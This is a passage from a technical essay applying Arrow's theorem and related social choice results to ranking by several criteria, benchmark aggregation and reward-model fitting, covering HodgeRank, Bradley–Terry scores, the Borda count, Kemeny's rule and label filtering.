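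3. Suppose it was skill, which put A above C. By independence, it does so whenever A is ahead of C on skill and behind on the rest. Now change the rankings so that skill has the order A, C, B, while C is ahead of both A and B on experience and references. A still ranks above C, and C ranks above B by weak Pareto, so A ranks above B. This holds whether A or B is ahead on experience and references. By independence, A therefore ranks above B whenever A is ahead on skill. Similar steps cover every other pair, so skill is a dictator.
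4. If skill and experience are not decisive together, references is a dictator. The argument is the same, except that it starts from all three criteria and gives skill and experience the same ranking.

Arrow and Hervé Raynaud's *Social Choice and Multicriterion Decision-Making* (1986) is the book-length treatment of the theorem for criteria. Some of the theorem's conditions are easier to reject for criteria than for voters. Non-dictatorship protects voters, but an employer who ignores references wrongs nobody. The 21 students who ranked partners by intelligence behaved as if that criterion were a dictator. Their choice may have been unwise, but disregarding looks and wealth wasn't unfair. The remaining objection to using a single criterion is practical. Saari (2021) warns in *Seeking consistency with paired comparisons* that choosing a city for a new plant on taxes alone could be disastrous.

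Gordienko and colleagues reject universal domain. They argue that metrics behave systematically and have well-known trade-offs, so a benchmark designer need not prepare for every possible combination of rankings. An employer who must choose her rule before anyone applies has less reason to assume that some combinations won't occur. Weak Pareto is harder to give up if the criteria cover everything she cares about.

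The case for independence is the weakest. In an election, it is hard to compare how strongly two voters feel, which is a reason to use only their rankings. An employer can compare criteria by asking herself how much experience she would give up for a point of skill. But some people have only rankings. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe a novice computer buyer who knows only how several consumer guides rank the models. He has no basis for judging the size of the differences, so he can't drop independence in this way.

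### What a weighted sum adds to the rankings

A weighted sum violates Arrow's independence condition. If skill and experience have equal weights, an applicant with marks of (3,1) beats one with (1,2) 4 to 3, but an applicant with (2,1) loses to one with (1,3) 3 to 4. In both pairs, one applicant is ahead on skill and the other on experience, so Arrow's condition requires the more skilled applicant to win both or lose both. The weighted sum can treat the pairs differently because it uses the size of each lead. It still satisfies a weaker form of independence, in which a new applicant can't change the order of two others as long as the weights and marks stay fixed.

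Keeping the majority vote but giving some criteria more votes than others would not be enough. In the hiring table, if every criterion has less than half the votes, any two can still outvote the third, so the cycle remains. If one criterion has more than half, it is a dictator, meaning that it alone decides every comparison.

Even when the employer knows the size of the differences on each criterion, they also need a rate of exchange between criteria. They can't add a lead of 12 months in experience to a lead of one point in skill until someone decides how many months a point is worth. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility remains even if a rule can use the size of differences on each criterion, as long as the ranking must not depend on the zero point or unit chosen for each one.

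One shortcut is to rescale each criterion so that the worst option on the list scores 0 and the best scores 1. The order of two applicants then depends on who else applied. Suppose X has marks of 8 for skill and 4 for experience, Y has 6 for both, and the rescaled criteria have equal weights.

| Third applicant | X after rescaling | Y after rescaling | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6,0) | (1, 0.67) | (0, 1) | X 1.67, Y 1 |
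| (0,4) | (1, 0) | (0.75, 1) | X 1, Y 1.75 |

The third applicant scores 0 in both cases and has no chance of getting the job, but determines whether X or Y does.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

John Harsanyi, another economist, gave a reason in 1955 for combining values by adding them. His theorem concerns lotteries, such as a coin toss that decides which of two applicants gets the job. Preferences fit expected utility if the value of a lottery is the average of the values of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Harsanyi was writing about individuals and society, but the theorem also applies to criteria. It makes three assumptions:

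- If the employer cared about only one criterion, her preferences among lotteries would fit expected utility. This is true of each criterion i, and uᵢ is the resulting value function.
- Her overall preferences also fit expected utility, with value function U.
- If two lotteries are equally good on every criterion, they are equally good overall.

It follows that, for some weights wᵢ and a constant c,

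U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c.

These assumptions alone allow negative weights. Guaranteeing positive weights requires a stronger Pareto condition, under which a lottery that is better on at least one criterion and no worse on any must be better overall.

The third assumption means that the overall value of a lottery depends only on its values on the criteria. Tossing a coin between two lotteries averages their values on each criterion and, by expected utility, their overall values. The overall value must therefore be a function of the criterion values that preserves averages, which makes it a weighted sum plus a constant.

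The theorem applies to the generalist from the earlier example, whose marks of (4,4) lose to at least one of the specialists, with (10,0) and (0,10), under any weights. An employer can choose between the two specialists by tossing a fair coin, though she can't hire their average. If the marks are expected-utility values, the coin toss is worth 5 on each criterion, so it is better than the generalist on both and therefore better overall. Its overall value is the average of the specialists' overall values, so at least one specialist must be better than the generalist.

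Someone who values balance can resist this conclusion in two ways. First, she may say that the marks are not her expected-utility values. If those values are the square roots of the marks, the coin toss is worth 1.58 on each criterion and the generalist is worth 2. The theorem still holds, but its sum is then an additive model of the marks with curved value functions. Second, she may reject the Pareto condition for lotteries. The coin toss looks better on each criterion beforehand, but whichever way it lands, she will hire someone who scores 0 on some criterion.

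The main objection is that the theorem supplies neither the weights nor the units. Expected-utility values have no natural zero or unit, so doubling every value on one criterion halves its weight. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until someone justifies the units on grounds outside the theorem. Harsanyi also assumes that overall preferences already exist. An employer who is still working out how much skill should count learns that some weights will describe her eventual preferences, but not what those weights should be.

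Sen and later John Weymark raised the related objection that expected-utility values may not measure how good something is. Suppose an employer is indifferent between an applicant with a skill mark of 4 and a coin toss between applicants with marks of 0 and 10. The expected-utility value of a 4 is then halfway between those of a 0 and a 10. She may think the applicant with a 4 is halfway between the other two in how good they are, or she may dislike risk. The sum is also only one way to represent her ranking of the applicants. Raising e to the power of each term and multiplying the results gives the same ranking, so the theorem does not show that the underlying values add up.

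### Separate votes on each pair

Saari draws a different lesson from Arrow's theorem. He proves a more general version in which the rankings can come from any source, including criteria. He also replaces the Pareto condition with the much weaker requirement that no pair's result is fixed in advance. He shows that independence is equivalent to having a separate rule for each pair of options. But transitivity is a relation between the results for several pairs, so a rule that uses only the rankings of one pair can't test for it.

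His example is a company deciding where to build a plant. Based on taxes and available land, the company ranks Boston ahead of Chicago and Chicago ahead of Atlanta. But it compares Atlanta with Boston on ease of parking, and prefers Atlanta. These preferences form a cycle, even though each comparison may be careful and sensible.

Looking at one pair at a time also discards information about how the two options compare with the rest. Saari illustrates this with two sets of rankings of five options, labeled here with letters.

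| Criterion | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, D, E, B | C, D, E, A, B |
| 2 | C, D, E, B, A | B, C, D, E, A |
| 3 | A, E, D, C, B | E, D, C, A, B |

In both sets, A ranks above B on criteria 1 and 3 and below B on criterion 2, so a rule that satisfies independence must order A and B the same way in both. In the first set, A is first and B last on criteria 1 and 3, and B leads by only one place on criterion 2. In the second set, A leads by only one place on criteria 1 and 3, while B is first and A last on criterion 2. Ranking A above B seems reasonable to Saari in the first set but questionable in the second.

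Engineers face a version of this problem when they use a Pugh matrix, which compares each design with a single base design and counts the criteria on which it is better or worse. Saari gives an example with five designs and three criteria. When the second design is the base, only the first beats it, so the first looks like the best choice. But the third, fourth and fifth designs all beat the first in direct comparisons, which the matrix leaves out because it compares designs only with the base.

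His remedy is to add up each option's pairwise margins of victory and defeat against all the others, then rank the options by their totals. This is equivalent to the Borda count, which is essentially what a scalar model fitted to the comparisons computes.

Totals of pairwise margins ignore any part of the data that forms a balanced cycle. In one of Saari's examples, 33 voters prefer B to A by 17 to 16, B to C by 18 to 15, and A to C by 25 to 8. B wins both of its comparisons, but A has the highest total, at 16 against 4 for B and −20 for C. Fifteen of the voters are split equally among the rankings B, A, C; A, C, B; and C, B, A, which form a Condorcet cycle. Saari argues that these 15 votes favor none of the three and should cancel. Among the other 18 voters, A beats B by 11 to 7.

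Anyone who thinks an option should win if it beats every other by a majority will reject this argument. Saari says his method avoids Arrow's negative conclusion, but it does so by calculating each pair's margin from all the pairs, which gives up independence as Arrow defined it. The order of two options can therefore depend on a third. Saari constructs a case in which removing the last of four options reverses the order of the other three.

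Gordienko and colleagues found such changes in HELM MMLU, a benchmark that records several metrics for 23 language models on exam questions in 57 subjects. They took the 15 most accurate models in each subject, ranked them by their average rank on accuracy, speed and output length, and then added one more model. In 44 subjects, the addition changed the order of at least two of the original models. In high school world history, Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth until the researchers added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others. GPT-3.5 then moved up to fourth and Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth.

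### Rankings that cannot form a cycle

Majority voting keeps independence, so it is attractive wherever cycles can't occur. Suppose the number of criteria is odd, no criterion has ties, and majorities put A above B, B above C and C above A. Any two majorities share at least one criterion, so some criterion ranks A above B and B above C, which gives the order A, B, C. By the same argument, another criterion gives B, C, A, and a third gives C, A, B. Every such cycle therefore contains the rankings from Condorcet's paradox, in which each option is first once, second once and last once. If one of the three options is never first, never in the middle or never last, there can be no cycle.

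Criteria are single-peaked if the options can be placed along a line so that each criterion has a best point and options get worse the further they are from it in either direction. This rules out cycles because, of any three options, the one in the middle is never last on any criterion. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from the questions on human aging.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
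|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-Preview | 85.7% | 0.47 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 83.4% | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | 76.2% | 0.38 | 1.01 |

Each model is best on one metric, counting lower times and lengths as better. But the metrics' rankings are single-peaked when the models are placed in the order shown. GPT-4-0613, in the middle, is never last, and it beats each of the others on two of the three metrics.

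Gordienko and colleagues also test two other restrictions. The first, group separability, means that any set of options contains a group that each criterion ranks entirely above or entirely below the rest. Among any three options, at least one is therefore never ranked in the middle. The second restriction is that any two criteria disagree about at most one pair of options. This excludes the rankings in Condorcet's paradox, any two of which disagree about two pairs.

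A majority ranking can be transitive even when voters' preferences meet none of the standard restrictions, such as single-peakedness. *Conditions for Social Preference Transitivity When Cycle Involved and A Ô-Î Framework* (2022) gives an example with five voters and three options that violates all of them, yet the majority ranks x first, y second and z third. Preferences that fail a test for single-peakedness therefore do not necessarily produce a cycle.

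### How often cycles arise

Arrow's theorem requires only one problematic combination of rankings, so it doesn't show how common such combinations are. Liu and colleagues calculate how likely cycles are when people rank language-model responses at random. With three responses, about 6% of the possible ways to divide people among the six rankings produce a cycle. As the number of responses grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast, even with only three people.

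Longer lists of responses are more likely to contain a cycle because they contain more sets of three. If three people rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible outcomes are cyclic, or 5.6%. If they rank 300 responses at random, the list can be divided into 100 separate sets of three, and the chance that none of these sets is cyclic is 0.944 to the power of 100, or about 0.3%.

Liu and colleagues extend the result to people who tend to agree about which responses are better. In this model, each response has a weight, and its chance of taking the next place in a person's ranking is its share of the total weight of the remaining responses. The result holds if all the weights stay between two fixed positive bounds. The list length at which a cycle becomes likely depends on those bounds, and it may be very long if some responses are much better than others.

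Under the same assumptions, the probability that one response beats all the others also tends to zero as the number of responses grows. With three people, it falls roughly as one over the square root of that number. If such a response did exist, a single cycle among hundreds of responses might matter little.

These calculations assume that people's rankings are independent draws from the same distribution. Criteria rarely fit this assumption, since two measures of accuracy may agree almost completely, while accuracy and speed may conflict. Gordienko and colleagues compared real metrics with random rankings, using three metrics at a time.

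| Number of models | Cycles with random rankings | Cycles in HELM MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 32.4% | 6.0% |
| 9 | 85.8% | 20.0% |

Cycles become more common in both columns as the list grows, but they are much rarer with the real metrics. Across all 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics tested, the majority ranking was transitive in 93.65% of 198,702 cases.

The same paper reports at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, which does not contradict this. The researchers searched for cycles and counted a subject as cyclic if they found a single example, so the figure shows that cycles exist in most subjects, but not that a typical comparison contains one. They took six metrics, including accuracy, running time and output length, and tried all 20 ways of choosing three. For each choice, they looked for any three models that formed a cycle, counting a metric's vote only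 when two scores differed by more than a small tolerance. With 22 models, that is up to 30,800 combinations of metrics and models per subject. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length.

The 93.65% figure has its own weakness, because four of the six metrics in that test checked answers for correctness in slightly different ways. The majority ranking was always transitive with three of these accuracy metrics, but only 80.84% of the time with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics.

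Gordienko and colleagues recommend testing for the three restrictions first and, if none holds, checking the majority ranking directly for cycles. If there is a cycle, a benchmark designer can look for one option that beats all the others. If no option does, she can take the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it, and choose from that group by the criterion that matters most to her. The researchers tried this on HELM MMLU and on PMLB and OpenML, two collections of datasets for testing classification algorithms.

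| Benchmark | Criteria | At least one restriction holds | Transitive majority ranking | One option beats all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | Accuracy, time, output length | 65% | 81% | 84% |
| PMLB | Accuracy, two kinds of robustness | 27% | 81% | 95% |
| OpenML | Accuracy, training time, test time | 5% | 50% | 76% |

No rule based only on rankings can guarantee an employer or a benchmark designer a result that meets all of Arrow's conditions. How often this matters depends on the options and criteria. On OpenML, with seven algorithms, half of the datasets had no transitive majority ranking, close to the share that random rankings would produce. A single algorithm still beat all the others on about three-quarters of the datasets, and the procedure gave a shortlist for 18 of the remaining 19.

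## What a scalar model learns from comparisons that form cycles

A program that fits scores to comparisons returns scores even when the comparisons form a cycle. Suppose annotators repeatedly compare three responses from a language model, and pick A over B 81.8% of the time, B over C 73.1%, and C over A 62.2%. These majorities form a cycle, so the fitted scores must contradict at least one of them.

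Log-odds measure how far such data are from fitting any set of scores. The log-odds of A over B are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B, so an even split gives 0. In this example, the log-odds are 1.5 for A over B, 1.0 for B over C, and 0.5 for C over A.

Under a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds for a pair equal the difference between the two scores. These differences cancel around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, so the log-odds must add up to zero. This total is called the cycle sum, and for the comparisons here it is 3.0.

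### Splitting the comparisons in two

*Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) describes a method, now known as HodgeRank, that separates the part of the comparison data that scores can explain from the part they can't. It finds the scores whose differences fit the data with the smallest sum of squared errors.

With three options and equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit has the same error on every pair. A small increase in A's score reduces the error on A over B and increases the error on C over A by the same amount, so these two errors are equal at the best fit. The same argument applies to B and C. Because the score differences cancel around the loop, the three errors must add up to the cycle sum of 3.0, so each is 1.0.

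| Pair | Log-odds | Explained by scores | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B over C | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| C over A | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Sum of squares | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

If the scores average zero, A gets 1/3 and B and C get −1/6 each. The squares in the last two columns add up to the total because the two parts are orthogonal (their products sum to zero). Jiang and colleagues call the circular part's share of the total the cyclicity ratio, which here is 3.0 out of 3.5, or 86%.

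The scores put A above C, although 62.2% of the annotators' choices between them favor C. With three options, HodgeRank subtracts the loop's average log-odds from each preference in it. This reverses any preference weaker than the average, including the one for C over A. The preference for B over C equals the average, so B and C get the same score.

The circular part can be large even when there is no cycle. The thesis adviser with rates of 90%, 90% and 70% has a cycle sum of about 3.5, higher than in this example, yet his HodgeRank scores give the right winner in every pair. The cycle sum measures the departure from Bradley–Terry probabilities, and only some departures reverse a majority.

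The circular part should be zero for exchange rates. If changing dollars into yen, yen into euros and euros back into dollars made a profit, the logarithms of the three rates would not sum to zero. Jiang and colleagues checked the rates between seven currencies and found that the logarithms around such loops did sum to zero, up to the computer's rounding error. All the rates could therefore be calculated from a single price for each currency.

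Film ratings were less consistent. The same researchers took six films from the Netflix prize dataset and compared two films only when the same customer had rated both in the same month. They reported a cyclicity ratio of 0.30 when they counted which film each customer rated higher, and 0.77 when they averaged the differences in stars. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper also gives a ratio of 1.15 for a third version, and a ratio defined this way can't exceed 1.

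It is more useful to compare the circular part of the preferences with the scores for individual pairs of films. For each triangle of films, the researchers divided a third of the cycle sum by the score difference between two of the films. If the absolute value of this ratio is above 1, the circular part is larger than the score difference. This happened in only two triangles, with values of 3.6 and 4.1, both times for the pair *Witness* and *October Sky*. The order of those two films also depended on how the researchers averaged the ratings, while *The Waterboy* came last every time.

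Jiang and colleagues conclude that a ranking can be reliable on a coarse scale but not on a fine one. They give the example of gourmets who can't agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second set to the first.

### Loops with missing pairs

When annotators have not compared every pair, a third part can appear. Suppose there are four responses, and the only comparisons are A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A, each with log-odds of 0.5. The log-odds around the cycle sum to 2.0, and by symmetry the best-fitting scores are all equal. But no three responses have all been compared with each other, so checking every triple would not reveal the inconsistency.

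Jiang and colleagues call this the harmonic part, which is consistent on every triangle in the data but inconsistent around a longer loop. The earlier result that every cycle contains a cycle of three doesn't rule this out, because it assumed that people had compared every pair.

Comparing A with C would turn the harmonic part into an ordinary circular one. If the log-odds of A over C are x, the loop from A to B to C and back to A has a cycle sum of 1 − x, and the loop from A to C to D and back to A has a cycle sum of 1 + x. The two sums add up to 2 for any x, so at least one of these triangles must be inconsistent.

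A harmonic part, meaning inconsistency around loops longer than triangles, can appear only when some pairs have not been compared, and large datasets may have few such pairs. In the Netflix data, 99% of the possible ratings are missing, but fewer than 0.22% of film pairs have no customer who rated both. For n options, computing the scores takes about n³ steps, but separating the harmonic part from the inconsistency around triangles can take up to n⁹.

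Preference data for language models can fail to reveal cycles. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences about chatbot responses, each comparison shows a conversation with two possible final responses. Two responses can't form a cycle, so a separate pair of scores for each conversation would match the majority preference in every comparison. Inconsistency appears only when a reward model has to apply the same features to many conversations. A low cycle count in such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that the annotators' preferences are free of cycles.

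### Bradley–Terry scores follow the Borda count

Developers usually fit reward models by maximum likelihood, which chooses the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry model fitted this way scores one option above another if and only if the first has a higher Borda count, which is an option's average rate of winning against all the others.

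The proof starts from the condition for the best fit. Let u(a) be the score of option a, and let σ be the logistic function. If someone raises u(a) slightly, the loss on each comparison of a with c changes in proportion to the predicted probability minus the observed one. At the minimum these changes cancel, so for every option a,

Σ σ(u(a) − u(c)) = Σ P(a over c),

where both sums run over all the other options c. The fitted model therefore predicts exactly as many wins for each option as it had in the data, although it may assign them to the wrong opponents.

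Suppose u(a) is higher than u(b). Then the model predicts that a is more likely than b to beat any third option, and more likely than not to beat b. The predicted total is therefore higher for a than for b, and so is the observed total, because predicted and observed totals match. If the scores are equal, the totals are too. So u(a) is higher than u(b) exactly when a's observed total is higher than b's.

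In some datasets no finite scores give the best fit, for example when one option always wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues handle this by adding a small penalty on large scores. The penalty adds a term to the left-hand side that also rises with u(a), so the conclusion still holds.

In the running example, A wins 59.8% of its comparisons on average, B 45.7% and C 44.6%. The fitted scores are about 0.26, −0.12 and −0.15, which rank them A, B, C. HodgeRank left B and C tied because it averaged log-odds, whereas the Borda count averages probabilities. Jiang and colleagues show that HodgeRank also gives the Borda ranking if everyone compares every pair and the method starts from each person's wins and losses.

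| Pair | Observed | Predicted by the Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 81.8% | 59.4% |
| B over C | 73.1% | 50.7% |
| C over A | 62.2% | 39.9% |

Each of the three predictions is 22.4 percentage points too low, which is the circular part expressed in probabilities. The fit has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.680 per comparison. Predicting 50% for every pair would give a loss of 0.693, and predicting the true probabilities would give 0.573. The scalar model therefore achieves only about a tenth of the reduction in loss that a pairwise model could achieve on these data.

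A Borda count records how often an option wins but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of this on learned scores, using simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's value equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, its value is either twice its number or zero, depending on a coin toss hidden from the model. An option at 0.9 is worth 0.9 on average but wins only about half its comparisons. An option at 0.79 is worth less but wins 89% of its comparisons. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, so the option at 0.79 scored higher.

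The same paper gives a hypothetical example of a college admissions chatbot. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The few who need the grant would benefit greatly from the information, but the comparisons don't record how much, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

### When some pairs come up more often

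The theorem assumes that developers choose pairs uniformly at random, have unlimited data, and let the model give each option any score. Uneven sampling can change the ranking even if nobody's preferences change.

The condition for the best fit still holds, but each comparison counts in proportion to its frequency. Two options may have faced different opponents, so the one with the higher score doesn't necessarily have the higher average win rate. In the running example, showing one pair five times as often as each of the others gives the following rankings.

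| Pair shown more often | Ranking of the fitted scores |
|---|---|
| A and B | A, C, B |
| B and C | A, B, C |
| C and A | C, A, B |

In each case, the model ranks the pair that appears most often in its training data the way the majority does. Someone who controls which pairs annotators see can therefore choose whether A or C comes first. If the probabilities had come from a Bradley–Terry model, uneven sampling would have made no difference given enough data, because the same scores would fit every pair exactly.

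Sampling is often uneven in a more regular way, because developers draw both responses from a language model that produces some kinds of response more often than others. If the two draws are independent, every response is compared against the same mixture of opponents. The proof still works, except that the scores now rank responses by their average win rate against that mixture, so common opponents count for more than rare ones.

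This can make the top-ranked kind of response change with each new reward model. Suppose the language model at first produces three kinds of response, A, B and C, equally often. The reward model ranks A first, so training makes A more common. Once A makes up 70% of responses and the others 15% each, a new reward model will rank C first, because C usually beats A. If C then rises to 70%, the next reward model will rank B first, and if B rises to 70%, the one after that will rank A first again.

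*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) analyses repeated rounds of this kind, each of which increases the share of high-scoring responses and then refits the reward model. It shows that the process can stop only when all the responses still in circulation have the same score. The paper calls this outcome degenerate because the reward model no longer ranks anything. A successful run that left only one response would also meet this condition, so the result doesn't by itself show that repeated training fails, though nothing in the process guarantees that it settles.

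### Building a utility function from partial preferences

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the same least-squares idea in a proposal for working out what a person values. He starts from partial preferences, which are separate judgements about a few outcomes, each weighted by its strength, and aims to combine them into one utility function over all outcomes.

His first method turned each partial preference into a small utility function and added them up. With equal weights, each preference adds half a point to the preferred outcome and subtracts half a point from the other. Suppose someone prefers A to B, A to C, B to C, B to D and B to E. A and B then both total 1, even though the only direct comparison between them favors A. One more preference, for B over another outcome F, would put B above A.

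The method also counts some information twice. Preferring A to B and B to C already separates A from C by 1. The preference for A over C follows from those two and on its own implies a gap of only 1, but adding it widens the gap to 2.

Adding up points this way is the same as counting wins minus losses. This gives the Borda ranking when everyone has compared every pair, but here B was in four comparisons and A was in two. B's score catches up with A's because B won comparisons with weak outcomes that were never compared with A.

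Armstrong's second method treats each preference as a target for the gap in utility between two options. It then chooses the utilities that minimise the weighted sum of squared differences between the actual and target gaps.

| Outcome | Adding points | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2/3 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −2/3 |
| D | −1/2 | −1 |
| E | −1/2 | −1 |

A is now above B, and the gap between A and C is 4/3, a compromise between the 2 implied by the chain through B and the 1 implied by the direct comparison. Further wins for B over new outcomes would not change the gap between A and B.

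For two-way comparisons, Armstrong's method is HodgeRank on an incomplete set of pairs, except in how it uses the weights. HodgeRank keeps the size of a preference separate from its importance in the fit. Armstrong uses one weight for both because, he argues, the two generally go together in humans. With the log-odds of the running example as weights, his method gives A 0.70, B −0.26 and C −0.44. The preference for C over A is the weakest, so it has the least influence on the fit, and the method overrules it by a larger margin than HodgeRank does.

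Some outcomes may have no chain of comparisons connecting them. If the only known preferences are A over C and B over D, they don't determine how A and C compare with B and D. Armstrong gives every unconnected group the same average utility because there is no information to tell the groups apart, and Jiang and colleagues' formula happens to do the same. This arbitrary choice ranks A level with B, and would do so even if A and C were holidays and B and D were illnesses.

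### Deleting comparisons instead of averaging them

Another approach is to find the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices and discard the choices that disagree with it. Social choice theorists call this Kemeny's rule, after the mathematician John Kemeny. With 1,000 comparisons of each pair in the running example, the ranking A, B, C contradicts 1,073 choices. Rankings that start elsewhere in the cycle contradict more, with 1,291 for C, A, B and 1,465 for B, C, A.

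Kemeny's rule always ranks an option first if it beats every other by a majority, which the Borda count may not do. But Kemeny's rule is harder to compute. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible rankings, and finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Jiang and colleagues report that the problem is NP-hard even with only four voters. HodgeRank only requires solving a set of linear equations.

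Kemeny's rule and the Borda count can produce very different rankings. The option that Kemeny's rule ranks first always has a higher Borda count than the one it ranks last, and Kemeny's rule always ranks the option with the highest Borda count above the one with the lowest. According to a theorem by Saari and Vincent Merlin that Jiang and colleagues cite, these are the only restrictions on how the two rankings can differ.

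A compromise is to minimise the absolute errors in the scores instead of the squared errors. A linear programme can do this quickly, and a few wildly wrong comparisons affect the result less. But this method doesn't determine a ranking when the comparisons form a single loop. In the running example, the errors must add up to 3.0 however they are divided, so putting the whole error on C over A is no better than putting it all on A over B. The first choice ranks the responses A, B, C and the second ranks them B, C, A.

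### What richer features change

So far, each option has had its own score, but a reward model for language computes the score from features of the prompt and response, which usually come from a pretrained language model. Two responses with identical features must get the same score, so the scores can't reflect other differences between them, including any that would have revealed a cycle.

Dong and colleagues measure this with the excess loss, which is how much worse the reward model predicts choices than a model that knows every pair's true probability. They prove that it splits exactly into two parts:

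- The embedding loss is the cost of what the features hide. It compares each pair's true probability with the average over all pairs that look the same to the model.
- The agreement cost is what remains. It compares those averages with the probabilities that the scores imply.

In the example, the first of three responses beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 2/3. The log-odds around this cycle sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.1. The responses have two yes-or-no features, with values (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) respectively.

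A model that uses only the first feature can't distinguish the first response from the third. One of them beats the second response two times in three and the other loses to it two times in three, so their average win rate against it is one half. Equal scores fit this average perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero and all the excess loss comes from information missing from the features.

A model given both features can distinguish all three responses, so the embedding loss is zero. But the best scores for a symmetric cycle are still equal. Adding the second feature therefore moves the loss from one part to the other, and the total excess loss stays at about 0.057 per comparison of two different responses.

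The general theorem is weaker than this example may suggest. Suppose each richer set of features distinguishes everything the poorer one did. Dong and colleagues show that the average squared error from hidden differences then can't rise. For cycles, they show only that a lower bound on their weighted frequency can't fall. The actual frequency may rise or fall as features are added.

The best achievable total can't get worse either, provided the score can be any function of the features, because a model can ignore a feature it doesn't need. Richer features can increase the agreement cost, but only by revealing losses that the old features hid. An increase therefore doesn't show that the old features gave better predictions.

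Dong and colleagues also measured the two parts on three real datasets. Jester contains ratings of jokes, Sushi contains rankings of types of sushi, and MT-Bench contains human judgements of chatbot dialogues. They converted the first two into pairwise comparisons, and described the items in all three with features from pretrained text encoders. On each dataset, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they used more dimensions.

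The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, which the researchers present as support for a tradeoff. The best achievable total can't rise as features are added, so the increase at higher dimensions must have another cause. The fitting procedure may not have found the best scores, or the richer features may not have preserved every earlier distinction. The researchers also tested direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In that test they kept the trained model fixed while varying the features, so the totals were not the best achievable.

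Each person's ratings in Jester and rankings in Sushi are transitive, so any cycles in these data must come from pooling people, as in Condorcet's paradox. Agreement cost can also arise without cycles, as it did with the thesis adviser's choices, so its increase alone doesn't show that majority preferences formed a cycle.

### Filtering out contradictory labels

Developers can also remove comparisons before fitting a model. Jiang and colleagues suggest finding the comparisons that cause the inconsistency and removing as few as possible. Developers now select comparisons on a large scale when training reward models. Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models released in 2025, was trained on about 26 million comparisons selected from a pool of 40 million. People verified some of the labels, and language models screened the rest, guided by those checks.

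Filtering labels can make a reward model look better without improving it. Suppose a developer fits scores to 1,000 comparisons of each pair in the running example and drops every label that contradicts the scores. This removes 1,073 of the 3,000 labels, including all 622 choices of C over A. The ranking A, B, C now agrees with 100% of the remaining labels, but it agrees with only 64% of the original labels, while a pairwise model could agree with 72%. A reward model trained on the filtered data would also become far too confident, since that data contains no choices of C over A.

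A filter that keeps only the majority label for each pair would do the opposite. It would drop the 378 choices of A over C and keep the 622 that favor C, making the cycle unanimous. So two reasonable definitions of a contradictory label lead to opposite decisions about the same pair.

Whether a filter removes mistakes depends partly on how often annotators repeated each comparison. With five labels per pair, the cycle sum of 3.0 has a standard error of about 1.8, so a cycle this strong could easily be due to chance. With 100 labels per pair, the standard error is about 0.4, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

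Repeating the comparisons can't show whether a lasting cycle comes from individual annotators or from pooling labels. To find out, developers need to know who gave each label and which criterion they used. HH-RLHF illustrates the problem for a model without this information, since annotators chose the more helpful response in half the data and the more harmless one in the other half.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on the combined data. They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer, and counted how often each one scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

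| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Many of the labels that contradict each other in the combined data are correct answers to different questions. If a helpful but harmful answer had the higher pooled score, a filter based on those scores would remove the harmlessness labels against it.

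The same researchers propose a model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number, and they measure the share of the variation in scores that the responses explain. In one version, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined, so the model detected the mixture without being given any information about it. Random error would also lower this share, so a low share is a reason to inspect the labels but doesn't justify deleting them.

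Keeping the disagreement also helped on jailbreak prompts. When the researchers judged each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted range, another version of the model scored the harmful answer higher on 13.4% of these prompts, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, two points below the ordinary model's.

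## When a fitted weighted sum overrules criteria that all agree

People who judge responses by different principles will disagree on many pairs, but on some pairs every principle favors the same response, and a reward model should favor it too. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that the usual way of fitting a reward model can produce one that favors the other response. This can happen even when no one has cyclic preferences, because every voter in the paper's model ranks the options by a weighted sum.

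### Voters as directions

Their model, which they call linear social choice, describes each option by a list of numerical features. The learned reward is a weighted sum of them:

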